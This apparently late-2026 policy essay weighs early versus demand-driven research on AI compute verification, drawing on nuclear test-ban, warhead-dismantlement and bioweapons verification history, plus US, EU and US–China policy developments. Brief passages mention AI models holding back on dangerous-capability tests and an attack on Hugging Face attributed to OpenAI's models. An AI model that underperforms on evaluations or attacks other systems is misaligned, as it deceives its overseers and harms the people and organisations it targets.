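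Wildeford could reply that governments don't need new chips if devices outside the chips are good enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya outlines a system of such devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and its claims are deliberately firm so that experts will correct them.

It is uncertain how quickly anyone could install a system like this. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* looks at ways to confirm that chips are only running existing models. It argues that the most important measures are reliable proof of how the chips use their processing power and memory, frequent wiping of that memory, and very accurate re-running of outputs. Training would hardly slow without these measures, but probably would slow with them if developers used today's algorithms. However, none of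 them is obviously feasible at short notice, and they might not help much if AI systems were already inventing better algorithms quickly. It therefore seems worth building prototypes before a crisis, although they are more technical than most of the work on Wildeford's list. One of his readers made a similar case for a working prototype, while agreeing that cryptographic proofs of training could wait.

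Trust between rival states may be the hardest thing to build quickly. A government that depends on a monitoring device will want its own engineers to take it apart first, and those engineers need to know what to look for. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a community working on AI verification for treaties is "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. Emergency spending by the US government would not create one. The Chinese government might mobilise its own experts in a crisis, but nobody knows how long they would take to understand the problem, let alone accept an American design.

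Wildeford's own argument also suggests building some sophisticated tools early. He thinks officials will use technical tools in an emergency only if the national security community already understands them. Attestation meets that condition only if somebody deploys it, attacks it and explains it to officials well before the emergency.

### How many people could take part

Wildeford's estimate of fewer than 100 people is compatible with the Institute for Progress's "barely 50", because the institute counts only technical verification, while Wildeford also counts monitoring, which can include satellite images and intelligence work. Neither explains how they made the count, so the estimates suggest only that the field has dozens of people rather than thousands.

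The field's small size supports both sides. A government could surpass everything the field has ever done with a modest emergency budget, but few people could train the newcomers. Suppose each experienced researcher can train ten others in three months. A field of 50 would then grow to 550, and a field of 100 to 1,100, both far short of a hundredfold increase. Under this assumption, doubling the field today would double the workforce at the end of the interim deal.

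Recruiting researchers may therefore be a better early investment than building any particular device. People who have spent two years on a cryptographic scheme that nobody adopts could still lead a team in an emergency. Wildeford's prizes would also help, because he wants them to attract specialists in hardware, intelligence and arms control who have never worked on AI.

The table sorts several kinds of work by when governments would need it and whether a crash effort could replace an early start.

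| Work | Needed in the first weeks? | Could a crash effort replace an early start? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection protocols | Yes | No, because inspectors need them immediately |
| Accounting for chips | Yes | Only partly, because old sales are hard to trace |
| Attestation on existing chips | Useful if officials already trust it | Engineers could improve it quickly, but trust takes longer |
| Devices outside the chips | Probably not | Perhaps, if prototypes already exist |
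| New chip features | No | No, because a design cycle takes years |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | No | Possibly, if the main obstacle is a shortage of researchers |
| Joint testing with China | No | Unclear |

New chip features are the clearest exception to Wildeford's order. Governments would not need them in the first weeks of a crisis, but if governments want them for a durable agreement a year later, a chipmaker has to start work before the crisis. A funder can limit the cost by paying in stages. Writing a specification and persuading a chipmaker to reserve space for the feature are fairly cheap, and the chipmaker can still drop the feature before production if the politics or the chips have changed.

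## Arms-control research done before there was a treaty

The case for building early depends on tools taking longer to develop than political openings last. We can test this against the history of arms control, because governments have several times funded verification research long before they had a treaty to verify. Their methods for detecting nuclear tests eventually went into a treaty, but their methods for checking warheads did not, and a study of how to inspect for biological weapons led to talks that collapsed.

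### The ban that seismology was too late for

By 1958 radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect violations. Explosions in the air or the sea were easy to detect. A deeply buried explosion can be detected only by its seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957.

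They still agreed on a design with 160 to 170 land stations, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test-ban treaty). The network was supposed to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Within months, data from new US tests suggested that it would do so only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a country cheating on a ban could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a large cavity.

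Both warnings proved exaggerated. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number of earthquakes indistinguishable from explosions was about zero. Cavities were also hard to prepare. A US project budgeted $3.2 million for one to hold a small test explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. In the short run, the research hurt the prospects for a ban because its first results were alarming and wrong.

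Immature science could also have produced a lopsided treaty. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. US experts converted magnitude m to explosive yield Y, in kilotons, with the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log₁₀ Y

which made the limit about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. The same limit would therefore have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

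Because nobody trusted the instruments alone, the negotiators argued about inspections. The United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between 8 and 10, while the Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered two or three. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made both governments more flexible, but they never agreed on a number. In July 1963 they took ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty had no verification provisions, since each side could already detect such tests on its own. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

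This sequence resembles the one Wildeford expects for AI, in which a crisis leads to a quick deal that relies on existing surveillance. It also shows what governments may have to leave out of such a deal. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, only a few years too late, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. But better seismology might not have been enough to secure a ban on underground tests, because US military chiefs supported even the limited treaty only on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continued.

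### Vela and the Group of Scientific Experts

In March 1959 a US panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, up from about $0.7 million. The government provided the money, mostly through Project Vela, a programme of the Defense Department's research agency. Vela included a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States.

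The most useful discovery was a way to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong. By the early 1970s researchers had shown that the method worked even for fairly small events.

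More money probably could not have produced these results by 1963. Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements came from monitoring real underground tests after the limited ban. Seismologists needed explosions to study, and there had been very few before then.

Vela's funding did not depend on a treaty. The United States wanted to know about Soviet weapons tests whether or not it could ban them, so the program was also useful in an arms race. Earth scientists used the network's seismic records too, and these provided important support for the theory of plate tectonics.

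International work started more slowly. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after a 1973 meeting of experts that occasional meetings would achieve little. Sweden formally proposed a permanent group to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the main negotiating forum in Geneva. The Conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. The United States took part from the first session. The Soviet Union and several of its allies joined within about a year, and China sent an expert by 1986.

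The Group designed a worldwide system for sharing seismic data and kept the design up to date for almost two decades, testing it three times. In the first trial, in 1984, stations mostly used the telex lines of the world's weather services to send short summaries of the signals they had detected. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings by satellite, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third began in 1995 as a prototype for a permanent system.

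Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994, after 156 states had supported them at the United Nations (Acronym Institute, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The negotiators' mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the Group's work into account. The treaty was open for signature by September 1996. The Group's design probably shortened the talks, but it had been available for years without leading to negotiations.

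Some of the Group's members helped build the real system. Svein Mykkeltveit of the Norwegian research institute NORSAR joined in 1986 and led the planning of the third trial. He then worked on verification for the treaty's preparatory commission from 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR.

### A network that works without the treaty

The treaty has still not entered into force, because several of the named countries that must ratify it have refused. Governments built most of the monitoring network anyway, since a country can host sensors on its own territory without a treaty in force. The network is designed to have about 300 stations, which either detect waves in the ground, sea and air or sample the air for radioactive particles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the cost of verification at about $100 million in 2020. The network detected all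 six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

It also has other uses. Tsunami warning centres receive its data. Its sensors tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011 and recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. In 2017 its underwater microphones helped in the search for a lost Argentine submarine. These uses would hardly justify the whole cost, but they give more governments a reason to keep paying.

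### Warhead checks that no treaty has adopted

Checking that a country has given up nuclear warheads is harder, because inspectors must not learn how the warheads work. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, worked on a version of this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They looked for a way to monitor plutonium from weapons without revealing its shape or composition, and held 98 joint events, according to the IAEA's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

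They settled on an "information barrier", a device that takes sensitive measurements inside a sealed system and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail". Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that a container had to pass three checks:

1. It contains plutonium.
2. The plutonium is weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
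3. The plutonium's mass is above an agreed minimum.

The working group planned its sampling to detect a loss of 1% of the monitored stock. If 1% of the containers in a large store were false, checking 300 at random would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

The three parties chose not to try to prove that a container held a real warhead, which would have raised far greater security concerns. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that inspectors may be unable to confirm a weapon is genuine without opening it and learning its design.

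In 2002 the working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. By then the project had lost its political support. A separate agreement on plutonium had drawn attention away from it in 2000, the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda it belonged to, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The parties declared the project a success and closed it. The project left a model agreement, which Shea and Rockwood (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, still considered a possible basis for a treaty.

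In 2007, Britain and Norway began a project that Hoibraten (2011) calls the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In June 2009 they rehearsed an inspection at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway with their roles reversed, Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), they also carried out the first field test of the information barrier technology they had developed together, using two prototypes.

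The work continued in larger partnerships, including one in which Sweden and the United States joined the original two countries, but no treaty uses it. Governments can also support such research to look committed to disarmament while keeping their weapons. The subtitle of *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study of the British research, pairs "substance" with "performance".

Both projects left behind prototypes, procedures and experienced people. Their central idea may also be useful beyond its original purpose, since proposals for AI inspectors that release only a yes-or-no answer rely on the same principle. But the equipment has had few other users, because hardly anyone outside disarmament needs a device that recognises weapons-grade plutonium without revealing its shape.

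### Biological weapons: a study followed by a collapse

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. In 1991 many members wanted one, but the United States doubted that inspections could work, so they compromised on a technical study known as VEREX. By September 1993, government experts had compared 21 ways of checking compliance, from reading scientific journals to stationing inspectors at factories. They found that no single method would be enough but that some combinations could help.

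Secret production of biological weapons was a much harder problem for researchers than seismic detection of nuclear tests, because nothing about it is as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion. A vaccine plant can use the same equipment as a weapons plant, and a few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days.

Formal talks on an inspection protocol began in 1995. By 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text. The US delegation rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would miss a determined cheat and expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence work. Iran, China and others were also an obstacle, because they wanted the protocol to end export restrictions that a group of mostly Western suppliers had placed on biological equipment. The talks stopped, and members did not return to verification in a formal working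 group until after 2022.

VEREX had answered a question about methods, but governments also disagreed about how much cheating they could tolerate and how much secrecy they would give up, and no list of methods could settle that. Richards and Zavales describe the same problem in 1958, when US officials asked scientists whether a test ban could be monitored. The scientists could estimate what a monitoring network would detect, but whether that was good enough was a political decision.

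### What separates the cases

| Research | Uses without a treaty | Did rivals take part? | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection | Intelligence, earth science, disaster warning | Yes, from 1958 | Large budgets from about 1960, a permanent expert group from 1976 | Treaty signed but not in force, network operating |
| Trilateral Initiative | Few | Yes | Six years | Model agreement, never used |
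| UK-Norway Initiative | Few | No, two allies | From 2007, later through wider partnerships | Prototypes and exercises |
| VEREX | Few | Yes | A study of less than two years, then talks | No inspection protocol |

Political will was necessary in every case, but nobody could rely on it. Changes of government in Washington and Moscow help explain the end of the Trilateral Initiative, and the Bush administration rejected the biological weapons protocol within months of taking office. The US Senate had already voted against the test-ban treaty in 1999. Funding research on all three subjects would still have left a funder heavily dependent on one country's politics. Research on test detection survived best because so many other people wanted the data.

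Including rivals in the research seems useful but not sufficient to produce a treaty. Soviet and American experts who had analysed the same recordings had less to argue about when negotiations began, but Russian and American experts also worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, which did not lead to a treaty. For AI, the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop verification capacity together. Such a programme would resemble the Group of Scientific Experts more than anything governments have yet set up for AI.

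Berkner's $18 million a year would be roughly $200 million today, more than twice the total annual budget that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. Vela is therefore poor evidence for what a few dozen researchers with philanthropic grants could achieve.

### Baker's optimism about AI

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable challenges of verifying limits on very large AI training runs would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. This would require developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited inspection system that governments can strengthen later.

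The optimism rests partly on past performance. Baker divides nuclear agreements into three types and finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each has had no known major failure. That claim is defensible but less reassuring than it sounds, because these systems have faced few serious tests.

The first type covers countries that promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Seven of them pursued such weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on sites that countries had declared and missed the programmes of six. Iraq hid some of its work in buildings next to inspected ones. North Korea was the only country where inspectors found early evidence of a false declaration, and US intelligence judged in the 1990s that it might already have one or two bombs.

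After Iraq, many countries accepted stronger inspections that let inspectors also look for secret sites. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme under these rules, and counts the discovery of undeclared activity there as a success. But tips from other governments led the IAEA to at least some of the sites. In 2025 the agency concluded that they had belonged to a programme that ended in the early 2000s, so detection took well over a decade.

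The second type is missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. Only one secret violation has been alleged under a treaty with extensive inspections. It involved a Russian missile that the United States denounced in 2014, about five years after its development began. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so intelligence agencies deserve the credit for detecting it, as Baker largely acknowledges.

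The third type is test bans. The network detected all six North Korean tests, but that record is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 61%, using a 95% confidence limit. North Korea also announced its tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect an explosion that someone had tried to hide.

The weaker systems therefore provide the more informative record, and they failed mainly at undeclared sites. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it relied on inspecting known data centres. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors can find later, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. However, the supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than that of uranium, which makes new chips easier to count.

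Baker's second recommendation, to start with a limited system, has better support. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors, expanded to all declared nuclear facilities, and began to cover secret ones in the 1990s. After the Iraqi failure, the IAEA could quickly introduce environmental sampling because its existing agreements allowed it. Powers that each country had to ratify took years longer, and many countries still do not accept them. Research that prepares for an AI agreement should therefore cover inspectors' legal powers as well as their equipment.

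### How far the history applies to AI

These are only four projects, and people remember them because they produced networks, reports or well-known disappointments. Verification research that ended quietly leaves less of a record, so the true success rate is probably lower than these cases suggest. All four also concern verification, so they are weak evidence about whether governments would adopt early work on weight security or evaluation.

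The greatest difference is how quickly the thing to be detected changes. A kiloton explosion shakes the ground as strongly today as it did in 1958, so seismologists could keep improving their instruments to detect the same signal. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year, a detector that took eight years to develop, about as long as Vela took, would have to find training runs less than a six-thousandth as large as those it was designed for. The Group of Scientific Experts met about twice a year for 18 years before negotiations began, and a similar group for AI would need to revise its designs much faster.

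## Policy demand: the case for and against following it

The engineers who built information barriers for nuclear warheads solved a problem that governments then lost interest in. Researchers can try to avoid this by following policy demand, meaning what governments and other decision-makers currently ask for, fund or require by law. But demand can disappear, sometimes before researchers finish the work it prompted.

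### Four kinds of demand

Stating a wish takes very little effort, while a funded request comes with money and a legal duty usually comes with penalties. Researchers can only predict needs that nobody has voiced yet.

| Kind of demand | Example | What it offers researchers | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wish | An open letter asking for tools to slow frontier AI | Attention, introductions to possible users | People move on to another subject |
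| Funded request | A contract to try to defeat monitoring devices | Money, a customer | The agency loses its budget |
| Legal duty | An EU rule that developers must evaluate certain models | Users who have to comply | Repeal, delay or weak enforcement |
| Need not yet voiced | A test for whether an AI system counts as "superintelligence" | Little competition | Nobody ever asks for it |

Some policy demands are firmer than a wish, because an official has to deliver something, but weaker than a law that companies must obey. For example, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a US government body, held its first meeting in October 2026. It commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report incidents.

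### Policy windows and governance demands

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is an influential account of why governments take up an idea at one time and not another. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport, and described three largely separate "streams": problems that people think the government should address, proposals that specialists have developed, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three. It usually closes soon, so a proposal that nobody has worked out in advance tends to miss it.

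In Kingdon's account, specialists often have a solution before they have a problem to attach it to. They may discuss it for years, which gets officials used to the idea. Proposals are more likely to survive this period if they look technically feasible, so research can affect policy even when nobody in government is asking for it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave similar advice in 2020. He uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain large-scale effects. For example, people may demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. He thinks technical researchers can help prevent extinction mainly by anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years.

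Anticipating a demand means predicting it early enough to start work, and fulfilling it means supplying a method that meets it. Legitimising a demand means helping people see that it is likely to become a legal or professional standard. Researchers can do this by showing that the demand can be met. Companies can easily call a demand impossible, and therefore unreasonable, if the method it requires is ten years away, but this becomes harder once the method exists. Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because that would make honest demonstrations less convincing too.

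Critch also saw value in responding to existing demands. He saw research on fairness and on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) as a response to pressure that already existed in 2020, and thought it made AI governance as a whole more credible. But he considered work on upcoming demands even more important.

### What researchers gain by following demand

The main advantage of following policy demand is having a ready user who can explain what the tool has to do. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo asks companies and governments which claims they most want to verify. These might include that certain chips are only running existing models, or that a company is using a model that passed particular tests. Some of the firm's tools can check several claims, but others suit only one, so an engineer who guesses wrong about which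 claims matter to users may waste a lot of work.

Users who want a research result also have a reason to provide the data for it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of certain powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and describe how they protected the models' weights. By contrast, outside evaluators who rely on voluntary arrangements often get only a few days with a model.

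Laws can also create demand by requiring things nobody knows how to do. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared official documents from the EU, the US and China with the methods available at the time. The table lists four requirements from the order and the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and adds their status in late 2026.

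| Requirement | Gap in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report very large training runs (EU and US) | Nobody could verify whether a developer was training a large model | Detectors work in small tests, but less well when operators disguise training |
| Test powerful models for dangerous abilities (EU and US) | Many risks had no tests, and the existing tests were of doubtful accuracy | Tests of cyber abilities are better, but tests wear out quickly and models may hold back |
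| Report on the protection of model weights (US) | Ideas such as tracing leaked models were not ready for use | A draft standard exists for the highest security level, but it is voluntary |
| Use suitable training data, with attention to bias (EU) | There was no accepted technical definition of fairness | The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems |

Researchers who chose their topics from these documents in 2024 would still have had relevant problems to work on at the end of 2026, even though the US order was no longer in force. Soder's *The Need for Technical Research & Expertise in Support of AI Governance* points out that governments also need people who can judge whether a proposed rule is feasible and turn it into a standard. Researchers can meet that need in weeks, without building anything.

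### What they risk

Policy demand can reverse, and it tends to draw many researchers into the same areas. Critch scored several research areas for neglect on a ten-point scale. His score for fairness fell from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, and his score for interpretability fell from 8 to 6. He expected both to reach 2 by 2030. The scores are subjective, and demand from policymakers is only one reason a field might grow.

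Demand also favours short projects. Officials want results before the next summit or election, and a government preparing for a meeting in eight weeks is unlikely to ask for a chip feature that takes two years. Researchers also have reason to keep such projects short, because the policy may change before they finish. If a legal duty has a one-in-four chance of repeal or delay each year, it has a 75% chance of surviving a one-year project but only a 42% chance over three years.

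A simple formula combines most of these considerations. Let b be the benefit of a tool, d the chance that somebody still wants it when it is ready, f the chance that it fits what they need, and a the chance that somebody else would have supplied it anyway. The expected contribution is

b × d × f × (1 − a)

Suppose d is 0.8 for a project that follows demand and 0.3 for one that anticipates it. Because demand attracts other researchers, a is 0.75 for the first project and 0.1 for the second. If both tools are certain to fit, following demand contributes 0.20b and anticipating it contributes 0.27b. But if f is 0.9 for the first project, which has a user's advice, and only 0.5 for the second, which doesn't, the contributions become 0.18b and 0.135b. The better choice therefore depends largely on how crowded the field is and how much a user's advice would improve the tool. Researchers can investigate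 both before they commit to a project.

### The repealed order and the EU's delay

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A two-year project started when the order was signed would have lost its legal basis before it finished. The work might still have had a user, because the US institute that tests AI models continued under a new name.

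The EU's change was milder. The AI Act places strict duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. The EU has delayed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were late.

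The delay weakens the argument that a law will create dependable demand for missing methods, because the EU gave companies more time when the standards were not ready instead of enforcing the duties anyway. But the delay also gave researchers who were running late up to sixteen extra months, and it left in place the separate duty to evaluate the most compute-intensive general-purpose models.

### Audits after the order

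Demand for outside checks has since grown elsewhere. California's SB 813 is supposed to lead to certified AI verifiers by 2028. Another California bill, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors, and Illinois SB 315 adds to the demand for audits. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or drop the audits.

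Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is not keeping up with their capabilities. He wants public, standardised testing tools. He set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, so he knows what officials need but may also benefit from the demand he describes.

Auditors need many of the same things under a state law as under a voluntary accord, including tests with known error rates and secure access to private models. Someone who worked on these in 2024 because of Biden's executive order could offer the results to a Californian verifier today, but someone who built software for the order's reporting requirements would probably have to start again.

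### The new Congress

The elections of November 2026 may increase demand in Washington. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House would have to join them.

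Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, therefore looks for ways around the veto. Congress could put money for CAISI into a bill that a president can hardly reject, such as the annual defence bill. It could also pass measures popular in both parties, and he suggests requiring companies to secure their model weights against theft before training more powerful models. Companies would then urgently need better weight security, although some of the necessary buildings and hardware take years to put in place.

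Public opinion is a weaker signal. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, but such a wish can persist for years without becoming law. He expects strong rules to win enough votes only after another shocking incident. Lawmakers with little knowledge of AI would then join the debate, and he guesses that the slogan would be "ban superintelligence". Officials would need a testable definition of superintelligence, which is one need that researchers could anticipate.

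### What the US–China dialogue asks for

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

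The public agenda for the US–China AI talks in November looks more like demand for evaluation science than for treaty verification. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, describes the policy window as already open. It proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a serious risk and on which incidents they must report, how quickly and in what detail. It adds that they left specific issues for the November round because they had very little time in September.

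The definitions are far from settled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Researchers could help by testing proposed definitions on past cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That work could take weeks and would not require access to a rival's secrets.

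After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues rated the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited, so the agreement would be hard to verify. So far, neither president has publicly asked for a way to do so.

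The same week also showed the limits of this cooperation. The US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including rented chips in overseas data centres. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

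The US and China scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Verification as a test case

Verification research began years before the demand for it became prominent. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, which appeared a month before the language model GPT-3. The researchers wanted experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make claims about AI development verifiable. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for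 pacing AI development. A few weeks later, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, described the people working on verification as "a small group of engineers".

The tools are still immature. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network cables of a single rack of chips and re-runs some of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring methods and publishes the results, including failures. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal, but he told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence doesn't exist today.

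Supporters of early work can argue that without it, the letter's signatories would have been asking for something nobody had started. Engineers could begin pilots in 2026 because others had already worked on the basic designs. Supporters of following demand can answer that six years without a committed customer produced small prototypes, and that the builders still don't know which claims to check.

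This history can't settle the argument, because the early effort was so small. Even 50 people working on verification throughout those six years, probably more than the field had at the start, would have put in only 300 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that would have cost $90 million. The US panel that called for seismology research in 1959 wanted more than twice that total every year, in today's money. The AI tools might be much further along if anyone had funded them on that scale.

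The letter is also still only a request, and a vague one. The Institute for Progress notes that it could cover many different policies and that the letter does not justify its main claims in any detail. The verification programme the institute proposed in response had no known government funding as of December. Someone who joined the field because of the letter would have found more interest than before and a few customers, but no legal duty that depended on the work.

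### Can a working tool create demand for itself?

If Critch is right, a tool can create some of its own demand by making it harder for opponents to say that a rule is impossible. Suppose a rule becomes law only if enough politicians want it and it survives the objection that it can't work, and that a working tool raises its chance of surviving that objection from 40% to 90%. If there is a 60% chance that enough politicians want the rule, the tool raises the chance of a law from 24% to 54%. If there is only a 5% chance that they want it, the tool raises the chance of a law from 2% to 4.5%. The chance more than doubles in both cases, but it rises by 30 percentage points when political support is likely and by only 2.5 when it is unlikely.

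Chip tracking fits this pattern fairly well. Nvidia's own tracking tool probably made it harder to argue that the Chip Security Act was infeasible, but the bill still spent more than a year in Congress. By the time congressional leaders cleared it for the defence package, a scandal had brought new scrutiny of alleged smuggling of Nvidia's chips and given politicians a reason to act.

Available tools can also influence what governments regulate. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests where they could already detect them. The EU's evaluation duty applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, probably in part because developers can measure computation more easily than danger. This can do harm if a regulator adopts a convenient measure and neglects a more important one.

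The clearest evidence against the idea that technical solutions lead governments to act comes from nuclear arms control. The Trilateral Initiative found no technical obstacle to monitoring plutonium from weapons, yet no government has used its model agreement. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted, but negotiations on the comprehensive test ban treaty did not begin until 1994.

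Recent demand for AI rules has also come more from events than from tools. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The signatories of the July letter asked for tools largely because suitable ones did not yet exist. A researcher who hopes a prototype will create demand should therefore first check whether officials who already want the rule worry that it wouldn't work.

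### Signs that should make a researcher switch

A sign of policy demand should change a research plan more if it rarely appears when adoption doesn't follow. As an invented example, suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that a government will adopt a certain tool within three years. If prominent open letters appear in 80% of the cases that lead to adoption and in 50% of the others, a letter should raise the estimate only to about 15%. If governments set money aside in 60% of the cases that lead to adoption and in 10% of the others, funding should raise it from 10% to 40%.

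An appropriation is one of the better signs of policy demand. In the United States, a law that authorises a programme does not by itself provide money, so researchers should wait for the appropriation before they count on contracts. If Congress raised CAISI's budget from $10 million to close to the $84 million the Institute for Progress wants, evaluation and verification teams would have good reason to expect new customers and start hiring.

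Researchers can work backwards from a legal deadline. In December 2026, the first of the EU's postponed duties was about a year away and the second about twenty months. A team that needs eighteen months would miss the first date and should aim for the second. It should also leave time for companies to test the method, and have another use in mind in case the EU moves the date again.

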